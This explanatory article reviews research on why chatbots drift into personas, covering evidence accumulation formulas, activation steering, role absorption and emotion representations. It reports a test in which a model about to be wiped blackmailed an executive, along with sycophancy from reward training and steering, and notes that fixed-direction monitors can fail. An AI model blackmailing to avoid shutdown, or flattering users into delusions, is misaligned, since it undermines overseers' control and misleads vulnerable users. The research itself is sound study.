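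Mehta's chat logs partly fit this picture, but the users' influence and the chatbots' own both faded within a few turns, whereas the formula counts an echo from thirty turns ago as much as one from the last reply. This equal weighting is also hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely predicts where the next reply will fall. A realistic version would have to give old or repeated evidence less weight.

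### Testing the formula on yes-or-no questions

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version with such a discount. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, whether it would say various statements, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar questions in the context, each answered as a psychopath would. They measured the probability that the model would answer the new question the same way. For half of the statements the psychopath's answer was "no", so the model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing.

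They repeated this for narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose personas that the model was unlikely to adopt by default but could imitate well after enough examples.

They also used steering, which means changing the network's activations along a direction while it writes. They found a direction for each persona by subtracting average activations, much as Sofroniew's team did for emotions, and added varying amounts of it to the activations. A negative amount pushes the model away from the persona.

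Their equation predicts the logarithm of the odds that the model answers in line with the persona:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The number b is the log odds before any examples, so it is negative for a persona the model rarely adopts. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ measures how much evidence they provide. The steering amount is m, and the model's sensitivity to it is a. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped curve that barely rises at first, climbs steeply around 50 percent and then levels off.

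The exponent 1−α determines how much less each additional example counts. Earlier studies had found that the penalty for failing to predict the nth example of a pattern shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. Added up over N examples, the total evidence grows as N^(1−α). If α = 0, every example counts fully. If α = 0.5, the total grows only with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

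To represent the kindred spirit in this equation, we can set b to −2.94, the log-odds of 5 percent, and γ to 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. These numbers are also invented.

| Echoing replies | Share with no discount (α = 0) | Share with a discount (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 26% |
| 4 | 81% | 32% |
| 5 | 93% | 38% |

With the discount, the kindred spirit overtakes the assistant at the eighth reply instead of the third. Steering against the kindred spirit with a·m = −1 would delay this to the thirteenth.

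Bigelow and colleagues interpret the steering term as a change in the prior, which is how probable the persona was before the model read anything. Steering shifts the persona's log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains, while examples in the context count as evidence. The two effects add, so a model steered toward a persona needs fewer examples to adopt it.

The equation fits very well. The team estimated its four parameters from the model's behaviour at some steering amounts, then predicted its behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona's answers became more likely than not. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results, though Llama began to match the personas after only a few examples.

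These correlations are a bit less impressive than they look. Many of the steering amounts were only 0.1 apart, so the equation often only had to estimate a value between two close points on a smooth curve. The team also fitted it to averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it may describe a model's average behaviour well but still be little help in predicting when a particular conversation will tip.

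The model may not have been inferring a character. Bigelow and colleagues ran the same test on a task with no persona, in which the model had to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral after reading examples with swapped labels. The equation fitted this almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. The good fit shows that examples add up in a regular way, but the model could be learning a rule for answering questions rather than a personality. The test also measured only the answers, which could change even if the network's internal representation of the facts stayed the same.

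Steering usually worked in only one or a few of a network's layers, and very strong steering made the answers no better than chance. It had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also note that they considered only two options at a time, a persona and its absence. A real chatbot could move toward the persona of a therapist, a cheerleader or a conspiracy theorist as well as a kindred spirit.

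The experiment shows that context can overcome post-training. These chat models had been trained not to talk like psychopaths, but they did once enough examples appeared in their context. But 128 consistent answers are much stronger evidence than a typical chat contains, and none of the examples came from a distressed user. The results make it plausible that a chatbot could stay calm for many turns and then change quickly, but they don't show that this happens in emotional conversations.

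### Training that rewards warmth

A simpler explanation is that developers may have trained chatbots to echo their users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *the void* is partly about how a character fills in its own gaps. In a discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist also mocks developers who optimise a model on users' thumbs-up ratings and are surprised to get a "horrible sycophant". The online post *are we aligning the model or just its mask* also describes this kind of training as a likely cause of sycophancy.

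Developers also want some of this warmth. Marks and colleagues state that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. If a model learns that sympathetic replies to sad users score well, it will sympathise from its first reply onward, without needing to infer from the transcript that it is a kindred spirit.

Several results from the previous section fit this explanation better than the persona account. The models in Li's experiment offered more support whatever the user's mood, and the companion chatbots in Chu's study were more joyful and less angry than their users. A character who shared the users' feelings would have been angry when they were, but a model trained to please would try to soothe them.

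Reward training doesn't explain everything, since nobody rewards a chat model for answering like a psychopath. Marks and colleagues also point to emotional outbursts that seem to serve no purpose in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content, though Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage this. They think the network is predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would feel.

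Both explanations can be true. In the persona account, rewarding agreeable replies is evidence that the Assistant is an agreeable character, so it would raise the kindred spirit's starting share. If that share rose from 5 to 20 percent, it would reach 87 percent after three echoing replies instead of 59. In the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, post-training would set b, and the conversation would add the evidence.

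Inconsistent ratings could make this worse. Raters disagree with each other, and one person's preferences can vary from day to day. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that this inconsistency could leave a wider range of possible Assistants after training, so that the model plays noticeably different characters in different contexts. This is only an argument so far, but it would explain how feedback meant to produce one pleasant character could fail to do so.

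### Is there anything behind the character?

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying network has no agenda or authentic voice behind the roles it plays, so a chatbot provoked into making threats hasn't revealed its true self. They were mainly writing about base models, though, which have had no post-training. Marks and colleagues are less sure that this holds for the chatbots people use, and they lay out a range of possibilities.

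One view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the opposite extreme is the view that it is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view is that post-training may have produced a router, a simple mechanism for switching between personas. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the router might learn to search for the persona each user finds most engaging. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

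A router like this would combine the two explanations of drift. For a lonely user, the most engaging persona might well be a kindred spirit. The router would choose that persona because it was rewarded for engagement, but the chatbot would seem to be absorbing the user's mood. Marks and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and don't report finding such a router.

The network may also be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. The Assistant might start out decent and become corrupted without planning to, as the hero of *Breaking Bad* does. An emotional conversation could become a story about a chatbot that loses hope along with its user. If so, you could study the Assistant's personality in detail and still fail to predict how the story would change it.

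The evidence on these possibilities is mixed. When a chat model gets plain text without the usual chat formatting, it often behaves like a base model. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. If an agent with its own goals controlled the output, one might expect some sign of those goals in what the model wrote.

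But post-training affects more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The researchers tried 50 versions with different tasks, and the base model typically gave the two results about equal odds.

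In this experiment, Claude was writing the user's line, so the Assistant's preferences had affected its prediction about a coin. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the preferences, that it may have learned to predict outcomes the Assistant prefers, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. If traits can carry over between characters, the user's might also carry over to the Assistant, which would look a lot like drift. The experiment didn't test this.

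Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter. They are confident that personas explain an important part of how chatbots behave, but they don't know how large a part. They also worry that their evidence is biased, because features a network keeps from its original training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. The account could also stop working as post-training grows, although they didn't notice it getting worse in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. In April 2026, nostalgebraist published subjective observations that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent. If that is right, it may become harder to predict a model's behaviour by asking what its character would do.

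### How to tell the explanations apart

The persona account and the reward account make different predictions about several experiments:

| Experiment | If the network infers a character from the context | If training taught it to agree and be warm |
|---|---|---|
| Put the conversation to a base model | It follows the mood of the conversation easily, whether sad or hostile | It shows no special tendency to agree |
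| Train a model to be blunt | It starts further from the user, but enough context can still move it | It doesn't move toward the user |
| Have the user become hostile | It may become hostile too | It tries to calm the user down |
| Replace its earlier replies with calm ones | It becomes calmer | It changes little, because the user's last message is the same |

Base models should provide the clearest test because they have had no reward training. If a base model took on a user's despair, that would show that text prediction is enough to produce the effect, but not that it is the main cause in chatbots, which have a much stronger default character. The experiment would also need to control for ordinary human behaviour, because people in the training text agree with each other fairly often.

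None of these works compares a base model with its chat version over a long emotional conversation. Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models without measuring them, and Bigelow and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis in base models, which suggests that post-training builds on characters the network has already learned. But this doesn't show how readily a base model would follow a user's mood.

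In Sterna's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 responded very differently to the same messages, and post-training probably accounts for much of that difference. Both explanations allow for this, because in the persona account different training produces different starting odds. A model that stayed the same however much one-sided context it read would count against the persona account. The models that Bigelow and colleagues tested did change, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with emotional conversations and with models trained specifically to resist such change.

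Li's results favour the reward account for angry users, but those users were angry at someone else and wrote only a message or two. A user who insulted the chatbot for fifty turns would be a harder test.

Replacing a chatbot's replies would be the most direct way to test whether its own words keep it in a mood. An experimenter could keep every user message in the job-seeker's conversation and rewrite the chatbot's "that's unbearable" and "people like us" as calm sympathy. If the next reply were calmer, the original replies would have been at least part of the cause, but not if it were just as hopeless. The experimenter would also have to check that the user's messages still made sense after the rewritten replies, because someone who had received calmer answers might have written something else.

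## Does a model absorb a role or only perform it?

When the chatbot agrees with the job-seeker that nobody will ever hire them, the network may just be writing what a despairing friend would say, as it can write a villain's threats. Or the conversation may have changed how the network processes that claim, so that it now treats it much as it treats a true statement. The user would read the same reply in both cases.

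A model's activations might show whether it absorbs a role or only performs it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in Google's Gemma 3 models. It studied factual claims instead of moods because claims can be checked against a right answer.

### Finding a direction for "factual"

Lampinen's team started with yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations while the network processed that word. This let them see how the network represents answers it would never give itself. They then fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifier scores each answer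 by the log odds that it is factual.

Such a classifier can easily detect the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the true one, because developers train chat models to answer truthfully and the two usually match. To separate them, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Within three turns the direction had flipped, and false answers to other science questions scored as more factual than true ones. The direction had apparently captured which answer the model was supposed to give.

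The team therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the classifier's training data, still labelled by what is really true. The new direction had to separate true from false whether or not the model was supposed to tell the truth, but it could still track something other than truth. For example, the training data contained nothing to separate "true" from "what this character would sincerely say", which differ when the character believes in healing energy.

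To summarise the results, Lampinen and colleagues calculated a margin. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score, then added up the differences:

margin = Σ (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

Here is an invented example with two questions, where "no" is the right answer to both.

| Question | Before: "no" | Before: "yes" | Difference | After: "no" | After: "yes" | Difference |
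|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras cure illness? | +3 | −2 | 5 | −2 | +3 | −5 |
| Are you a god? | +2 | −1 | 3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin is 5 + 3 = 8 before the conversation and −5 + 1 = −4 after it. A negative margin means the wrong answers score higher overall, although the right answer to the second question still scores higher than the wrong one.

### What happened over a conversation

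The main experiments used two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both to the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion weights) as if it had written the chatbot's lines. In both cases, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic fell below zero, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

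Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were right.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The consciousness figures are harder to interpret because the team counted a model's denial of having experiences as factual, which philosophers dispute. The factual answers are clearer for the chakra conversation. That conversation also affected answers about what the model is, such as whether it is a large language model, perhaps because the chatbot had been calling itself a god.

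The team also ran the consciousness conversation live, with nearly the same user messages but with Gemma writing its own replies, and the margin flipped there too. A model's representations can therefore change even when it didn't write the words itself, as long as the transcript attributes them to the Assistant.

Fiction had much less effect. The margin hardly moved when the model wrote a story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. After a story, the Assistant answers as its author, whereas in the chakra conversation it still answers as the character.

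In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

The effect also depended on model size. The 12-billion-parameter model also flipped by the end of the conversations, though somewhat less strongly, while the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, so its result doesn't show that it has a firmer character.

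Finally, the researchers tried steering with a separate direction, read just before the model answered. In a fresh chat, steering along it made "yes" more likely. The same steering still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. A correction tuned on short chats could therefore have the opposite effect in a long one, and a monitor that relies on a fixed direction could also become unreliable.

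### Is this role-play?

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge or "beliefs" haven't fundamentally changed. Their best evidence is the two-sided argument. If the first speaker had convinced the model that language models are conscious, the other side's next line shouldn't have reversed that so easily. Replayed and live conversations also gave similar results, which fits this view because the model seems to take on whatever role the transcript gives it.

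But a quick reversal doesn't rule out a weak, short-lived belief. A juror can agree with the prosecutor in the morning and the defence in the afternoon without pretending either time. Another of the team's results is harder to explain as role-play. When they added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user asked the model to review its replies, the model criticised them, and the margin recovered substantially but didn't get back above zero. If the representation depended only on the current role, becoming a critic should have fully restored the margin. Perhaps one turn wasn't enough to establish the new role, or the earlier claims still had some influence of their own.

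The experiments also cover only a few conversations and a narrow set of concepts. Asking the test question may change the role the model is playing. The team read the activations after the answer had been supplied, so they couldn't show that the flipped representation causes wrong answers. They also didn't establish how the flip happens.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Representations in Motion*. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie, or to agree with a user who was wrong about a fact, and tracked the activations through its layers. The earlier layers separated true from false statements much as they did when the model was told to be honest. In later layers, the direction separating the two rotated until it pointed almost the opposite way. The model seemed to retrieve the truth, then convert it into the answer the prompt required. A similar rotation occurred when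 the model had to work out what was on another person's left or right.

That would be fairly literally a performance, but it may not be what happened to Gemma. Lampinen's team found no early stage at which the truth was still intact. The flip was already present about a third of the way through the network, the earliest point where they could read factuality. Yang's main experiments also used explicit instructions to lie or flatter, whereas nobody told Gemma to say false things about chakras. That difference may matter less, because the rotation also appeared in role-plays without such instructions, including one where the model played a salesman with an incentive to overstate a product's quality.

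### Telling a role from a belief

Starting a fresh chat doesn't show whether a model absorbed a role or only performed it, because a conversation doesn't change the weights, and even a sincere change of mind would disappear with the context. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models to accept a false correction to a fact they knew. Afterwards, with the argument still in its context, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When the researchers replaced the argument with a neutral exchange, it answered correctly in 42. The effect wasn't statistically reliable in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested. Llama clearly hadn't lost the fact, but it would have kept it whether or not the argument had sincerely changed its mind.

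A better test can be done within the conversation. A model that has absorbed a claim should defend it when challenged and rely on it when reasoning about something else. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used similar tests on false facts that researchers had planted in models. In debates, models often abandoned facts that came only from a prompt but usually kept those they had learned through training on synthetic documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also requires the model to assert the false fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning that the prompt supplied it.

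Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied such tests to personas. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and chose false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, and scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had the model assert each false statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

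A prompt made the model identify as the character every time, but neither the prompt nor examples in the context changed the probe's readings much. The researchers also changed the model's weights by training it on 300 answers in a character's voice, putting it through a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training, or using harmful training data to make it broadly malicious, as in the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss.

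| Training | Shift of false statements toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that made the model malicious | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model in the first row defended true statements 65 percent of the time when its character would have accepted them, so it was not simply too agreeable to defend anything. It also often took back a false claim while still speaking as the character; a model playing Darwin, for example, could give up the aether.

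These results support the role-play view for changes within a conversation, which don't alter the weights. But they are hard to reconcile with Lampinen's flipped margins. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly read the activations at the end of statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen's team read them at the Assistant's own "Yes" or "No". This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the persona results barely changed when the statements were in the Assistant's turn. The choice of role may matter more. Training data contains plenty of text explaining what Darwin got wrong, but far less that settles what a chatbot is, and none about whether a particular user will find a job.

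### Chatbots as therapy clients

A user can also assign a role by how they set up a conversation. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and asked them questions from a list meant for human patients. The chatbots described their first training as a chaotic childhood and later training as punishment. Gemini wrote about "Strict Parents" and "Algorithmic Scar Tissue". Claude repeatedly declined to play the client. The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (January 2026) reported on the debate that followed, including the researchers' argument that the chatbots had "internalised" something.

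An enlarged version from July 2026 adds 525 sessions of controlled experiments. Khadangi and colleagues make no claim about feelings or internal representations, but they argue that role-play can't fully explain the stories. They counted how many of eleven themes appeared in each answer, such as shame, fear of replacement, training and limits. In one experiment, they asked the same questions either in one continuous conversation or each in a new chat. The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions, which they take as evidence that the stories don't need a long conversation to develop. That is true, but the two averages were bound to be similar because the first answer in either condition has no earlier conversation to draw on.

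The later answers are more informative. The number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 with each question in the continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 in the new chats, which adds up to a gap of about 0.7 by the tenth question. Since the user's questions were identical, the earlier conversation must have strengthened the story, though only modestly.

The case for something more stable than a role is weaker, because some of the themes, such as training and limits, are facts that any model describing itself accurately will mention. When the researchers told the models to use the third person and unemotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but training still came up in 60 percent of them and the overall score hardly changed. The themes that persisted may mostly reflect the models' knowledge of how developers built them, while the distress may have come from the role.

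Midway through some sessions, the therapist gave an authoritative summary saying that the client felt no shame and didn't see its training as punishment. Contradicting the story this way didn't reduce the themes, which might suggest that the models had absorbed it. But the summary repeated the words it was meant to displace and still called the model "the client".

On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire for people, the models' answers reached the human range for moderate or severe anxiety in 80 percent of sessions with a warm, supportive therapist and in 96 percent of sessions using a version of cognitive therapy. Their answers never reached that range with a neutral interviewer or with one who invited the model to say if it had no feelings.

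The warm and neutral interviews differed in their instructions as well as their tone, so comparing them can't establish that a kind voice makes a chatbot anxious. The warm therapist told the model it was a client, while the neutral interviewer called it a "respondent" and told it to avoid emotional reassurance. In the experiment that varied warmth and role separately, the therapy role increased the themes, but warmth didn't. Gemini's answers to a warm interviewer contained far fewer of them. That experiment didn't include the anxiety questionnaire, so warmth might still affect those scores. The study shows that an explicit role can change how a model describes itself, but not that a user can assign a role through tone alone, as the job-seeker seems to do by writing to the chatbot as a friend in the same position.

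### Does the difference matter to the user?

When the job-seeker reads "they won't", the sentence can do the same harm whether the network is performing despair or has taken it on, and the user can't see a probe's readings.

The distinction between absorbing a role and performing it matters more for what the chatbot does next. If the despair is only part of a voice, it may not affect the chatbot's answer to a practical question. Suppose the user asks whether to bother with a job application due on Thursday. A chatbot that helps write it isn't acting on its claim that nobody will hire the user. If it advises against applying, it is using that claim in its reasoning, which Sturgeon's team would count as a sign of belief.

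Even then, the chatbot might only be giving the advice its character would give. Geng's team found that a model's choices when using tools could keep changing after its stated beliefs had levelled off, so a role can affect actions as well as words. If a user follows that advice and misses the deadline, the consequences are the same whether the model believed the advice or was playing a role this consistently.

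## Does a model keep the user's emotions apart from its own?

To answer a despairing user, a model has to represent both the user's despair and the emotion the Assistant's reply will express. If it mixed these up, a sad message would push the reply toward sadness, which alone could explain why the job-seeker's chatbot wrote "people like us". Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly keeps the two apart, but it seems to do this by tracking whose turn it is, not by storing a separate mood for the Assistant.

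### From stories to emotion directions

The researchers derived their 171 emotion directions from short stories that Claude wrote. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey desperation through what a character did, said and thought. Otherwise the "desperate" direction might have captured little more than the word "desperate".

The activations came only from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. Subtracting the average activation across all emotions removed what the stories had in common, such as being short fiction.

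The remaining difference could still contain patterns unrelated to emotion. To find these, the team had Claude write emotionless dialogues and calculated the principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. They removed the top components, which together accounted for half of the variation, from every emotion direction. If a raw direction were (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues varied mostly along (1, 0), the cleaned direction would be (0, 4). The cleaning made the readings less noisy but didn't change the main results.

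The main axis of the resulting set separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and an emotion's position on it correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of its pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar axis in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. So this arrangement isn't unique to Claude, but these results don't show that other models separate speakers the same way.

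### Just before the reply

In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says they feel great because Tylenol has taken all their pain away, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 in another. The network's early layers show no clear difference between the versions at the digit that changes. In later layers, which combine the dose with the rest of the message, the "terrified" direction is more active for the higher dose. The difference peaks at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

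The user isn't terrified, so the model can't be copying the user's emotion. It seems to be assessing the situation and preparing a worried reply. A researcher therefore can't assume that an emotion reading taken during the user's message describes the user.

The team then wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the emotion in a good reply. One user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and another has been fired after fifteen years. Each message ends with "What do you think?" The researchers compared the emotion readings at the full stop before that question with those at the colon before the reply. The correlation was 0.11, where 1 means the readings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

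They also had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The average readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's statement. The reply's emotional tone is therefore largely set before the first word, and it is not just a copy of the user's.

The team chose prompts on which mirroring would be inappropriate, so the 0.11 doesn't measure how often Claude mirrors people. Even so, 0.59 is a substantial correlation. Sometimes Claude should match the user, and it did share one user's amazement at 3,000-year-old honey. The three correlations are also barely compatible, because if all three described the same readings, values of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to at most about 0.59. The 0.11 may come from a different selection of emotions, so it is safer to call that correlation weak than to rely on the exact figure.

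The "loving" direction became more active from the user's message to the colon in all eight cases, whether the user was frightened, bored or rude. It was also active before the reply in all twelve prompts of an earlier set, which ranged from a baby's first steps to a break-in. In this respect, Claude is more like the cheerleader than the mirror in the earlier table, because its warmth doesn't depend much on what the user feels.

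The user's emotion can still be active in the model during a warm reply. When one user wrote that everything was terrible, both "loving" and "sad" were active during Claude's answer, including on the words "I'm sorry you're going through a rough time." That sentence acknowledges the user's sadness without adopting it, even though the "sad" reading was high.

### Present speaker and other speaker

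To separate the two speakers' emotions more cleanly, the team had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. For example, an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. The team could then look for each speaker's emotion in both the user's turns and the Assistant's turns, which gave four directions for every emotion.

The four directions formed two pairs:

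| | During the user's turn | During the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The direction for a desperate user during the user's turn was very similar to the one for a desperate Assistant during the Assistant's turn. Both represent the emotion of whoever is speaking. The directions for the other party's emotion also resembled each other, but they were nearly orthogonal to the present-speaker directions, so activity along one kind hardly shows up along the other.

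In the two-number network from the beginning, the direction for a desperate present speaker could be (0.6, 0.8) and the one for a desperate other speaker (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the Assistant is replying and the activation is (4, −3). Its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 on the present-speaker direction and 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 on the other-speaker direction, so the network is representing a desperate user and an Assistant who isn't desperate. An activation of (7, 1) would give 5 on both, which we might expect during the phrase "people like us".

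The directions aren't specific to the user or the Assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same directions. The network apparently uses one general method for any two people talking, and probably learned it from ordinary text before post-training. The researchers can't rule out that Claude also has representations specific to the Assistant that they didn't find.

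If a chatbot has no separate representations for the user's emotions and its own, it needs no special mechanism to take on a user's despair. The same direction can represent the user's despair during the user's turn and the Assistant's during the Assistant's turn. The network keeps the two apart by detecting the change of speaker and computing how the new speaker would respond.

The other-speaker directions seem to help with this response. When the researchers gave Claude only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and steered it toward a frightened present speaker, it replied "I don't know what to do". Steering it toward a frightened other speaker produced "You're safe", and steering it toward an angry other speaker produced an apology. Not every result made sense. For example, with a surprised other speaker, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

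The team also checked which present-speaker emotions were closest to each other-speaker emotion. For an angry other speaker, these were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For a frightened one, they included "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "paranoid", "trapped" and "afraid". The researchers suggest that the last three may be a trace of emotional contagion alongside the protective response. A nervous other speaker was closest to "impatient" and "grumpy", which would be unhelpful but would not suggest contagion.

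Across all the emotions, an agitated other speaker tended to go with a calmer present speaker and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.47. For how pleasant the emotions were, the correlation was only 0.07. If these relationships carry over to real replies, Claude should tend to counterbalance a user's intensity rather than amplify it, as in turning "feeling sick" into "unbearable". But the correlations describe only angles between directions. They could also reflect the dialogues, since Claude may have written more convincing ones when the randomly assigned emotions suited each other.

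### Warmth makes Claude more agreeable

The constant "loving" reading matters because Claude's warmth affects whether it will contradict a user. The team tested this with users who claim very unlikely things, for example that a late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. Without steering, Claude's "loving" direction was most active where its reply validated the experience and less active where it gently offered another explanation.

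Steering showed that the direction can cause this agreement. Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic. Steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning more needlessly critical or negative. Steering toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but the effect on sycophancy varied with the steering strength.

One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested that the user was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the others, and proposed sealing a dated painting to test the idea. The researchers then steered Claude toward "loving" at a strength of 0.1, a push a tenth as large as the layer's average activation, and it called the ability "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". At −0.1, it made much the same points as the unsteered reply,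 but more bluntly. At −0.1 on "calm", it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist immediately.

A steering strength of 0.1 is large. In another test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be wiped and knew about an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Steering toward "desperate" at half that strength raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 0. Steering toward calm made Claude less likely to blackmail someone but more likely to humour a delusion, so a developer can't assume that more calm steering will improve behaviour overall.

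*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) measured smaller effects on a simpler test, in which a user states an opinion and the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. On philosophical questions, models normally agreed with the user 69 percent of the time. Steering them toward low arousal (less emotional intensity) reduced this to 65 percent, and steering them toward high arousal raised it to 71 percent. This seems to conflict with the Claude result, in which calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The results may differ because calm is also pleasant, or because choosing an answer is very different from replying to someone who thinks they can see the future.

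The Claude experiments suggest that if Claude simply caught a frightened user's fear, its replies would become harsher, not reliably more agreeable. The softer verdicts that distressed users received in Li's experiment therefore look more like the effect of warmth than of shared distress. This evidence is only suggestive, because steering pushes activations much harder and more uniformly than a conversation normally would.

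Claude's post-training may not be the main source of this warmth. The team compared the model before and after post-training on a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people and preferred the chatbot. "Loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both versions. Post-training mainly increased "weary" and "gloomy" and reduced "elated", and the model went from saying it was honoured by the user's trust to expressing direct concern. But the version before post-training already wrote like an AI assistant, so it had probably picked up some of its warmth from text by or about AI assistants.

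### The search for a lasting mood

People often stay angry while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar lasting state in Claude, using dialogues that began with a description of how a character felt. The character then either showed the emotion, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, told a story about someone with a different emotion, or talked about another person's feelings. The team trained a classifier on Claude's activations during that character's lines to identify which of fifteen emotions the character felt.

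The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of their dialogues and not a general signal for a speaker's mood. It was right 76 percent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 percent when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and even the passages with the highest readings contained little emotion.

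They did find directions for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. When users insulted Claude, it usually answered calmly, and an "anger deflection" direction became active while the ordinary "angry" direction didn't. This probably isn't hidden anger, since steering toward such a direction made characters in a story deny or play down the emotion and had little effect on how often Claude resorted to blackmail.

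A mood can still last without a constant signal, because the network can recover it from earlier in the context. The network stores keys and values for every token in the context. Attention uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and gets information from their values. It can retrieve information about a user's sadness from forty messages ago when it matters for the next word, even if no sadness signal was active in between.

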